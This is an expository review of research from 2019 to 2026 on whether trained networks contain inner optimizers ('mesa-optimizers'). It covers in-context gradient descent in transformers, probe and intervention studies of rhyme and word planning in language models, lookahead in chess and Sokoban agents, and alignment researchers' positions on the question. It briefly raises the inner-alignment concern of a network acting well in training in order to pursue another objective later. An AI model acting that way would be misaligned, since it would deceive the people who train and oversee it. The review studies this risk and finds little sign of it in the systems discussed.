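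Finally, Blaine suspected that GD++ had enough adjustable parts to fit whatever the researchers found, and wondered why it appeared only in networks with more than one layer. A commenter replied that the GD++ update is almost identical to what you would expect from gradient descent on linear regression. GD++ appears only in multilayer networks because it transforms the inputs for the next layer to use, and a one-layer network has no next layer.

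Blaine was harsher about a paper by Dai and colleagues, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), which claimed that GPT models secretly perform gradient descent. Dai and colleagues had rearranged the formula for attention to look like a gradient update, but hadn't identified a function that the update would reduce. Several of the similarities they reported between in-context learning and ordinary training were built into the comparison. They did test real GPT models, and found that the changes made by attention resembled those made by further training more than random changes did. But Blaine pointed out that any two changes that improve performance might resemble each other more than they resemble noise.

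*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* claims that gradient descent would rarely discover looping optimization algorithms. Its writer at first thought the experiments refuted this. After reading Blaine's post, he decided they didn't, because they showed an odd variant of gradient descent in a simplified transformer trained on very particular problems.

These criticisms are fair for GPT, but they don't undermine the result for a single linear layer, which Blaine praised. Two networks can also run closely related algorithms without matching exactly.

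### Next-token prediction on artificial sequences

One question Blaine had left open was whether transformers would still look like gradient descent without being trained specifically on regression. Later that year, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item was a list of numbers instead of a word, generated from the previous item by a hidden linear rule plus some noise. For example, a two-dimensional sequence might trace a point moving round a circle by the same angle at every step. Each sequence had a new rule, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing one.

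They proposed that the network fits a matrix Φ, its estimate of the rule, by reducing the squared error on the part of the sequence it has already seen:

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φ sₖ‖², summed over k = 1, …, t − 1

A single linear attention layer again learned to take almost exactly one step of gradient descent on this loss. In deeper transformers, including ones with ordinary softmax attention, the first layer joined each item to the one before it, which supplies the pairs needed to fit a rule. This is also the first step in an induction head. The later layers behaved much like linear attention when the items were long enough lists of numbers. Copying from the nearest match gets less accurate as the lists get longer, while least squares loses little accuracy.

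The algorithm they proposed for the deeper networks uses several layers to transform the data and then takes one very effective step of gradient descent. This gave GD++ a clearer rationale, because both methods use the extra layers to make the fitting problem easier. Networks with three and seven attention layers predicted about as well as three and seven steps of this algorithm, respectively. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks.

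The evidence for deep networks is still weaker than for a single layer, because it relies on similar performance and on probes of the networks' internal states rather than on matching their weights to the construction. One set of probes predicted the next item more accurately from later layers, but Blaine had already pointed out, in a reply about GPT, that you would expect this in any network whose layers build on one another. Another set found the transformed data that the algorithm requires, which is more specific to the theory.

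The trained transformers could also solve regression problems they hadn't trained on, but not very well, because they treated every pair of neighbouring items as an example. Suppose the prompt is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, where 1 goes with 2, 2 goes with 4, and 3 is the new input. The transformer would also pair 2 with 2 and 4 with 3. Least squares on all four pairs gives w = 1.04 and a prediction of 3.12, while the correct answer is 6. Inserting a fine-tuned separator token between the examples improved the results considerably.

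Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues answered the objection that earlier models had been trained specifically to learn from examples, and partly answered the objection about softmax. They didn't show that the same thing happens with language, since their sequences came from rules for which fitting a linear model is close to the best possible strategy.

They also pointed out that fitting the rule in this way can be a form of Bayesian inference, because penalized least squares gives the most probable rule under suitable assumptions about the noise and the possible rules. So the Bayesian and optimization accounts can both be true of the same network, since the Bayesian account describes the answer the network should reach and the optimization account describes how it calculates that answer.

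### Models trained on language

Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether the account applies to models trained on ordinary text. One reason to doubt it is that GPT-3's answers can depend heavily on the order of the examples, whereas swapping the two examples in the calculation above changes nothing, because 6 + 24 is the same as 24 + 6. Xie and colleagues also found differences of 10 to 40 per cent in their own transformers when they rearranged the same four examples. This doesn't rule out gradient descent altogether. A transformer can't use later examples when it processes earlier ones, so a version of gradient descent spread over several layers could also depend on the order.

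The evidence for induction heads is more direct. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did only somewhat better. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference. So these models needed their induction heads to learn from the prompt, at least on this task. This doesn't completely exclude the optimization account, because the heads could be supplying information to later calculations.

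*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) bears on Blaine's complaint about linearity. It proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent, which uses similarities between examples and isn't limited to linear rules. If so, gradient descent in the forward pass wouldn't depend on linear attention. But a model of how transformers classify examples falls far short of explaining how GPT answers a question about capitals.

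Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues deliberately built an optimizer into the network, a "mesa-layer" that solves the least-squares problem in full instead of taking one step towards the solution. In the small example, it would go straight to w = 10/5 = 2 and predict 6, apart from a slight correction to prevent overfitting. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer did better on the researchers' artificial sequences than an ordinary transformer with seven attention layers.

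*MesaNet* (2025) compared a model that uses this kind of layer with several other designs. Most of the model's scores were within two or three points of an ordinary transformer's. This suggests that solving small fitting problems is a practical way to process sequences, but it isn't evidence that training produces optimizers, because engineers built this optimizer into the model.

### Whether this is mesa-optimization in the 2019 sense

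Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues call an optimizer a "mesa-optimizer" mainly "to emphasize that it is acquired through training". The 2019 definition also requires the optimizer to search for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective.

A single linear attention layer doesn't really meet that requirement. It calculates a weighted sum without scoring w = 0 or w = 1, and the loss appears only in the researchers' explanation of why the sum is useful. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues noted that the same calculation is a standard way of averaging examples by similarity. Described that way, the layer is closer to an induction head than to a search.

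Networks with several layers come closer to meeting the 2019 definition, because each layer can improve on the result of the one before. Vendrov considered gradient descent a clear example of search, so on his view a deep enough network of this kind might qualify. But the deeper networks seem to use many of their layers for what amounts to solving linear equations, and Vendrov found it strange to call Gauss-Jordan elimination a search. So these networks meet the definition only on a generous reading, in which a rule for reducing a loss counts as representing that loss.

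Even then, the mesa-objective hardly conflicts with the training objective. Training rewards the network for predicting the next item, and the inner process fits the items so far. The two can differ, as when the network pairs the wrong items in a regression problem, but the result is a worse prediction. Unlike White's goal in a chess game, the inner objective stays the same from one sequence to the next, but it concerns only the numbers in the current sequence. It gives the network no reason to behave well in training so that it can pursue something else afterwards.

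## Experiments on planning and search inside trained networks, 2022 to 2026

A network can fit a rule to the examples in its prompt without planning. Other researchers looked inside networks for the planning and search that people had predicted between 2020 and 2022. Maxwell and Byrnes had expected a text predictor to prepare for words it hadn't reached yet, such as the next rhyme. A mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense would also have to generate candidates and pick the best one, and Wentworth expected a search that could take on new goals. There is now good evidence that language models prepare for words a short distance ahead. There is much less evidence that they compare candidates, and the best examples of networks doing so come from those that play games.

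### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two main ways to look for a plan inside a network. One is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict something, such as a later word, from the network's activations. A successful probe gives correlational evidence, because it shows that the activations contain the information but not that the network uses it. The other is to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected, which gives causal evidence.

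Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why probes aren't enough to show that a model plans. A model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need to plan, yet a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead.

They also repeated an experiment in which another group had taken successful probes as evidence of planning. A model read the first sentence of a story and then had to write a sentence introducing a new animal. Before the model began writing, a probe could often predict which of four common animals it would choose. For Meta's open model Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

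Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations determined the animal, the second animal should have appeared in the first story. It appeared less than 10 per cent of the time in every model they tested, and usually the animal didn't change at all. Information elsewhere in the prompt could have kept the original animal in place, so this doesn't prove that there was no plan. But what the probe found clearly had much less effect on the animal than the probe's score suggested.

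### What one position reveals about later words

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much the activations at a single position reveal about the words after the next one. They studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained to predict text, so their results apply directly to the kind of model debated in 2020. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and they wanted to know whether its activations at "in" already contain "York".

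Besides training probes, they moved the activations from "in" to the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model wrote "New York City" there. This worked best when they also trained a short artificial prompt to bring out the information. In the best layers, the output matched GPT-J's own predictions for later tokens more than 48 per cent of the time. A baseline that predicts each token only from the one before it matched them 20.1 per cent of the time.

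The 48 per cent figure is slightly inflated because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The model was also given the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it had to produce "York". Accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. For the token after next, accuracy was 95 per cent where GPT-J was at least 90 per cent confident of the next token, and 26 per cent where its confidence was below 30 per cent.

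This fits Byrnes's idea that GPT uses concepts spanning several tokens, since a name like "New York City" is one concept in three words. Moving the activations to another prompt tests their causal effect, but it shows only that they can produce "York" there. It doesn't show that GPT-J used "York" to choose "New", which Maxwell's kind of lookahead would require.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from three open families to predict later words in ordinary text. The probes' accuracy fell quickly with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. Nostalgebraist had predicted something like this when he compared text to weather.

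### Preparation on purpose and as a by-product

Activations at one position can help a network predict later tokens even if the network did not compute them for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that is useless for the current token because it will help later. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current token also happens to help later.

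Ordinary training can reward pre-caching, because the loss on a later token also affects how the network learns to process earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence in a method they called myopic training. If a model trained this way does about as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching can't be very important.

The first experiment used a task that requires a network to compute values before it needs them. At each step, the network receives a random number x and a switch. Usually the switch is off and the correct output is x. When the switch is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it should compute each one in advance, when the number arrives.

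An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to do this, and probes found the sine of each number in its first layer. When the switch was on 30 per cent of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a transformer trained myopically and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. It still learned to compute the sines in advance when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, although about nine in ten of them were then never needed.

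Language gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

| Training | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. In another test, a network could read the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions but had to predict only the current token. It reached a loss of 3.26, so an ordinary model of this size gives up very little accuracy on the current token to help with later ones. Murphy and Kinniment had this sacrifice in mind when they defined non-myopia.

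Pre-caching may happen more in larger models. Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on Pythia, a series of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pre-caching was more important in the larger models and was no longer negligible in the largest. The Pythia runs started from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so the comparison is less clean than the one for GPT-2.

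*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) provides correlational evidence for the by-product explanation in Gemma 2, a series of open models from Google. The features that seemed to exist for later tokens were less useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead than the features that served the current token.

None of this rules out the kind of lookahead in the zoo example. If a model works out "orangutan" in order to choose "an", Wu and colleagues would count that as a breadcrumb because it helps with the current token, but the model has still inferred a later word.

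### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The best-known evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Unlike GPT-J, it had received further training after learning to predict text.

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Anthropic researchers built a more readable substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. They traced which features contributed to a particular output, then tested the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

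Lindsey and colleagues' main example was a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The interventions make this persuasive. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the earlier words changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" in the original line also depended on the planned ending, because the "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons. When the researchers suppressed both words and boosted "green", Haiku became more likely to end the line with "green", but only if they made the change at the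 line break.

They then boosted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the boosted word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Haiku had followed this with a line about the peaceful night, but with "green" boosted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

So Haiku chose a word several words ahead and wrote towards it, as Maxwell and Byrnes had predicted. Maxwell's cheese poem is slightly different, because there the model had to check what each option would lead to and avoid "orange", since nothing would rhyme with it later. In the carrot poem, the first line is already fixed, and Haiku only has to recall words that rhyme with it.

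The two active words are the closest thing in this experiment to a search over candidates, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that Haiku worked out a line for each word and compared the results. The features for the sound of "grab it" activate both words, and the choice between them could depend only on which association is stronger. This is closer to Byrnes's picture of several possibilities held in parallel than to beam search.

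The "green" experiment also resembles the test that NicholasKees and janus proposed for a general-purpose search, since changing the target redirected the rest of the line. But writing a plausible line that ends in a given word is a narrow skill. A search that could plan a trip or a proof would need to accept far more varied goals.

Lindsey and colleagues reported finding features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed them or because Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from those successes.

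### Whether open models plan their rhymes

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) objected that Anthropic's evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from a model nobody outside the company could examine. The researchers tried a much simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To turn "-ick" rhymes into "-ain" rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in "-ain" and lines ending in "-ick", then added it at the end of the first line of a new poem. Gemma 2 9B had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After the change, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

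In nearly all the models, this change produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. That alone doesn't prove planning. For most models, the change worked well only at the last word of the first line. A model that chose a rhyme only when it needed one would take the sound from that word, which was now "-ain" instead of "-ick", and would also produce the new rhyme.

Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the middle of the second line also prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and had each model fill in the last word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer included a line to rhyme with. When the second line had been written under the intervention, the models filled in the new rhyme at a similar rate. They concluded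 that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui combined probes with interventions and reached a less favorable conclusion. In the largest models from all three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word well, and the signal generally became stronger with model size. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. For example, they might run a poem whose first line ends in "fright" with activations from one whose first line ends in "fear". The table shows how often the second line took on the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer.

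| Model | Change at the last word of the first line | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information that the probe had found at the line break. The other models relied on the rhyme word itself, and their line break probably contains the rhyme only because it attends to the last word. One of these models was a Llama model more than twice as large as Gemma, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

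In Gemma 3 27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of poems, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain.

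The rhyme information stored at the line break may not identify a specific word like "rabbit", and Ma and Rui's interventions don't test whether the model chooses the line's earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. But their result shows that models can rhyme equally well while storing and using that information in different places.

### Planning for "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning than most earlier work. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation causes it both to write the word and to write suitable text before it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using features similar to Anthropic's. Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study.

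One of their tasks was a larger and cleaner version of the test that Gwern had tried on GPT-3. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant". The two smallest models produced "a" for every profession. Performance improved steadily with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, since the models favour "a" anyway.

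Gwern's results had left open whether GPT-3 was just following word statistics. Hanna and Ameisen partly addressed this question by changing the features for "accountant" while holding the intermediate features fixed. Most of the effect on "an" disappeared, so the "accountant" features had not simply been promoting "an" directly.

The models with at least 8 billion parameters also chose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number they had to calculate. Smaller models could do the arithmetic but failed to use the result when choosing the verb, and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

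This is about as clear as the evidence for short lookahead gets. Like the zoo calculation, it doesn't require the network to compare plans.

Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the words in between changed too. But the changed words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the new rhyme features still in place, the model was just as likely to produce it after its original second line as after the one it had written under the intervention.

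Instead, their results looked more like the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku. The model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, certain features make it attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, the larger models produced the rhyme more than two words too early.

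Both results are compatible with a weak tendency to write towards the rhyme, much weaker than the one Haiku showed in the carrot poem. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line before testing whether the words of the second line led up to its rhyme, so even a slight effect could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which could easily hide a slight effect.

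Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that seemed to plan a short phrase. A feature for "night" could make a model write "in the night" in a children's story that would not otherwise have included the word there. But even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of attempts to introduce a word this way produced a coherent sentence that contained the word and had adapted to it.

### Size and further training

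The studies that compared models of different sizes generally found more planning in the larger ones, but in Ma and Rui's tests, size alone didn't determine whether a model used a rhyme at the line break. The general trend fits orthonormal's guess in 2020 that planning would appear as GPTs grew. However, orthonormal had imagined a model that plans a whole story, and these models rarely planned more than a few words.

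Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning comes late because it is hard to learn. The network has to identify a later word and also learn how to prepare for it, which seems to require different mechanisms for articles and for rhymes. Next-token training may also do little to encourage planning. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning on a model's own output to encourage planning more, because the model then has to continue from its mistakes.

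Most of the detailed work used models with further training, but Maar and colleagues tested both kinds and found planning in plain pretrained models as well, though usually less of it. Hanna and Ameisen got mixed results from plain Qwen-3 models. These were slightly better than the further-trained versions at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is", perhaps because that task involves arithmetic, which the further training had emphasized. The tests measured behaviour, so they don't show whether the plain and further-trained models used the same features. Still, training on text prediction is evidently enough to produce some short lookahead.

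### Chess and Sokoban

Chess players often have to search, which language models have little reason to do when they write a couplet. Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer that suggests a move in one forward pass. They used tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead.

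A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Replacing the network's activations on one square at a time gave causal evidence, because the squares where later moves in the solution would land had an unusually large influence on the network's choice of first move. Disabling particular attention heads gave further causal evidence.

So a transformer can learn to look ahead within a forward pass. But Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each position. They say they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. They also warn that chess may favour lookahead more than most domains do, and that their result doesn't carry over directly to language models.

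Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences of moves. How far ahead it looks varies greatly from position to position.

This is closer to a search over candidates than anything researchers have found in a text model. Vendrov's argument about limited computation doesn't rule out such a search. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking at every line seven moves ahead would lead to about 22 billion final positions, but following three promising lines that far involves only 21 positions. The network would need good heuristics to pick those lines. Shah had similarly argued that proposing plans is most of the work of planning.

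Leela's lookahead doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where a correct solution doesn't survive to the network's final answer. It examined whether lookahead had failed in these positions or something else had overruled it, and concluded that learned priors, the network's general expectations about good moves, can override lookahead.

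*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a fuller example of planning. It studies an agent that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no planning procedure built in. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. David Krueger, a coauthor, had argued in 2020 that lookahead can't improve a correct prediction.

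Probes showed that the agent represents where it will go and which way it will push the boxes, square by square. When the researchers changed these representations, the agent followed the altered plan. The agent refines its plan over several steps of computation, and giving it extra time before the first move helps it solve more puzzles. Bush and colleagues thought the process strongly resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

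This fits the 2019 idea of a mesa-optimizer much better than the rhyme results do, and Hubinger and colleagues mostly had reinforcement learning in mind. But the agent's network is recurrent, so the result doesn't carry over directly to transformers. Redirecting the agent's plan also isn't the same as giving it a new goal, since the altered plans still consisted of moving boxes around.

A program can play strong chess without a hand-written search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million games to predict the scores that the chess engine Stockfish gave to the possible moves in each position. To choose a move, the transformer scored each legal move once, with no tree search. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster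 level.

This supports the commenter who said in 2019 that AlphaZero would still be strong without its tree search. It is weaker evidence against search inside the network, because the researchers measured how well the transformer played, not how it worked. Leela's network looks ahead even when it plays without a tree search.

### Paths through graphs

Researchers can also train a transformer directly on a problem that requires search. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared transformers trained on artificial grammars with transformers trained on path-finding problems. On the grammars, the network's computation before each output carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding, it also carried a good deal of information about later steps, even when the model had learned only by next-token prediction. The evidence is correlational, but the difference makes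 sense, because you can often continue a sentence without knowing how it ends, whereas the first step of a route depends on where the route goes.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues tested this kind of problem much more thoroughly in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). They trained small transformers on an almost unlimited supply of graphs, made of points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, the network had to choose a next step on a path to the goal. The transformers learned to search when the training problems were carefully chosen, so their design doesn't make it impossible.

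The researchers traced how the networks did it. For each point, the network keeps a set of other points reachable from that point, and each layer enlarges all these sets in parallel by combining them. If B is in A's set and C is in B's, the next layer can add C to A's. At best, the distance covered doubles with each layer, from 1 step to 2, then 4, then 8, so six layers could cover 32 steps. NicholasKees and janus had thought a transformer might use this kind of shallow, parallel search.

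But the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs got bigger, and neither adding parameters nor having the model write out its search step by step solved the problem. This is some evidence against the view that larger language models will develop a robust search from scale alone, although experiments on small transformers can't settle what a very large one would learn from ordinary text.

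The algorithm reads its goal from the prompt, so it is retargetable in Wentworth's sense, but only to goals that are points in the graph. It works out every point it can reach and then checks whether the goal is among them, rather than scoring candidates against one another.

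## Who held which view, and who changed their mind

Few people in this debate estimated the probability that a pretrained language model would contain a mesa-optimizer. Most argued about a single mechanism, and several said they didn't know. The table lists each person's position and what they meant by "mesa-optimizer", or the closest concept they discussed if they never defined the term.

| Person | Date | Position | What they meant |
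|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | 2020–2023 | Text prediction may well produce mesa-optimizers, though reinforcement learning is likelier to | Internal search for options that score well on the model's own objective |
| Abram Demski (undecided about GPT-3) | 2020–2021 | Inner learners will become more common as models grow | Internal search in 2020, something wider in 2021 |
| John Maxwell (undecided) | 2020 | Training may reward lookahead, which a model could then reuse for planning | Internal planning that carries over to unexpected domains |
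| Gwern | 2020 | GPT-3 has learned how to learn | No definition, but he compared GPT-3 to other networks that learn with frozen weights |
| orthonormal | 2020 | A larger GPT may learn to plan | No definition |
| Steven Byrnes | 2020 | GPT-type models can't go far beyond ideas that are common in their training text | No definition |
| nostalgebraist | 2020 | Internal beam search would do little for a text predictor | Discussed only beam search |
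| David Krueger (undecided) | 2020 | Lookahead can't improve a correct prediction, but a network might approximate it to reach one | Discussed only lookahead |
| Rohin Shah | 2020–2024 | Capable systems will probably rely mostly on heuristics | In the strong sense, a search with an explicit goal that someone could replace |
| John Wentworth | 2022 | Training on varied problems favours general-purpose search | Discussed search that accepts many different goals |
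| Ivan Vendrov | 2022 | A fixed amount of computation favours heuristics | Discussed search that evaluates many candidates |
| janus (undecided) | 2022 | GPT's characters can have goals, and nothing suggests an agent behind them | A model with an objective other than prediction |

The table lists Byrnes's position on ability, but he apparently had a different view of search. In 2020 comments that seem to be his, he wrote that the transformer design was "already raring to go forth and mesa-optimize" as soon as training favored doing so. The two views are compatible, because a model could search among familiar possibilities without ever reaching an unfamiliar one.

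People on the forum also disagreed about whether bigger models would lead to dangerous AI, a question easily confused with the one about mesa-optimizers. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical LessWrong post from January 2022, names Gwern as perhaps the best-known person warning about scale and nostalgebraist as the main doubter, and calls Shah's views nuanced. But someone can worry about scale without expecting a mesa-optimizer. For example, the post takes seriously AI researcher Connor Leahy's argument that a large transformer could supply the world model for an otherwise simple reinforcement learning agent, which would have the goal while the transformer only made predictions.

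### What each of them would have counted

If GPT-3 learned a made-up operation from its prompt, Gwern would probably have called this mesa-optimization, since he brought up GPT-3 in reply to someone who thought learning with frozen weights was important to the subject. Shah wouldn't have, because he couldn't imagine an intelligent agent that didn't learn this way. Hubinger agreed with Shah about the bandit players, and his definition requires a search. Demski preferred a separate word, "mesa-learner", which he reserved for systems with a general method of learning. Nostalgebraist's objection was factual, since he thought GPT-3 was mostly identifying tasks it already knew.

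The participants split differently over whether something like a thermostat counts as an optimizer. Vendrov didn't count control as search at all, and Hubinger had said he probably wouldn't count a bag of heuristics as a mesa-optimizer. Maxwell worried much less about heuristics than about planning. Demski saw advantages in a search-only definition in 2020, but in "Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles" (2021) he claimed that the most useful definition doesn't require explicit search. Shah cared more about whether a system would competently pursue the wrong goal than about how it would do so.

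Demski's wider definition had its own problems. A commenter suggested the term "mesa-agent" instead, and Demski said he used to define an agent as something that both searches and controls. The commenter liked this, but had become unsure whether "mesa-optimizer" referred to a distinct set of possibilities or just redescribed all of them. It was unclear, for example, whether a policy would count if training updated it every minute, or every hour.

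The participants agreed more about a model that stores an objective separately from its knowledge of the world. Demski thought this might be the most practical definition. Wentworth's plan to replace an AI's goal depends on finding one represented somewhere, and Shah included an explicit goal in what he called the strong sense of the term. Hubinger counts a stored objective only if the model also uses it to search. Janus would presumably have asked whose objective it was, because GPT can represent a villain's aim without sharing it. Orthonormal and Krueger said too little about definitions to show where they stood on any of these cases.

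Hubinger and Shah could agree about what a bandit player was doing and still give very different impressions of how worried to be. Vendrov and Wentworth spent much of their exchange finding out that they used "search" to mean different things. But the four also disagreed about what gradient descent does, and would have even if they had used the same definitions. Hubinger and Wentworth expected training to favour search because it is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour, while Shah and Vendrov expected it to favour heuristics because they take less computation to run.

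### Hubinger in February 2021

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Hubinger how often the networks people train are mesa-optimizers. "I have no idea," Hubinger said, but he guessed that most systems at the time were not. The closest example he could think of was RL², an OpenAI project in which a reinforcement learning system learned its own reinforcement learning algorithm, much like Botvinick's bandit player. But he said nobody could look inside such a network and tell whether it was searching.

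Hubinger thought that OpenAI Five, the program that played Dota, was probably "a grab bag of heuristics" with little search, although it looked as though it was trying to win. He called this apparent goal a behavioural objective, meaning one that an observer can infer from what a system does. A mesa-objective, by contrast, has to exist inside the system. When Filan asked about a thermostat, Hubinger called it an edge case, so simple that he wasn't sure it had even a behavioural objective.

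Filan then described a badly written maze-solving program. The variable called "my_utility" measures the length of the path, and the one called "my_maximizer" contains a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path even though the names suggest it looks for the longest. Hubinger said that its objective was the negative of the labelled one, because that is what the program optimizes. He added that a tool that could read the labels in a network but not how the network used them might get the objective backwards. Wentworth's later proposal has the same problem, since someone who found where a model stored its goal would still have to know what the rest of the model did with it.

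Filan also asked whether someone who makes a plan to play Go, and then plans moves during the game, is a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought probably not, because the person is likely to be using the same mental machinery both times and so is one optimizer that optimizes for different things at different points. He didn't apply this to language models, but by the same reasoning, a model that takes its goals from the text and searches for White's best move, then for Black's, would be a single optimizer with a changing objective. His definition, at least as he used it here, doesn't seem to require an optimizer to keep the same goal.

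He said that reinforcement learning was more likely than language modeling to produce mesa-optimizers, and that it was easier to imagine how one would arise there. He thought a text predictor might manage with heuristics about grammar and how various people write, but that generating several possible completions and evaluating them would help a great deal, because language has few hard rules. People also search for the right word when they write, so a compact description of their writing might include a search. He concluded that mesa-optimization was less likely in language models but not "impossible or even unlikely".

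This is milder than his August 2020 remark that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes". He may not have changed his mind, since a task can meet every condition for producing mesa-optimizers and still be less likely to produce them than another task.

Filan also asked in what sense a search is simple, and whether it would still be simple when measured by the L2 norm of a network's weights. Hubinger said he didn't know. He guessed that writing a basic search into a network's weights wouldn't be very hard, but said he had no strong results to support this. Eighteen months later, Vendrov made the L2 norm part of his case against the compression argument.

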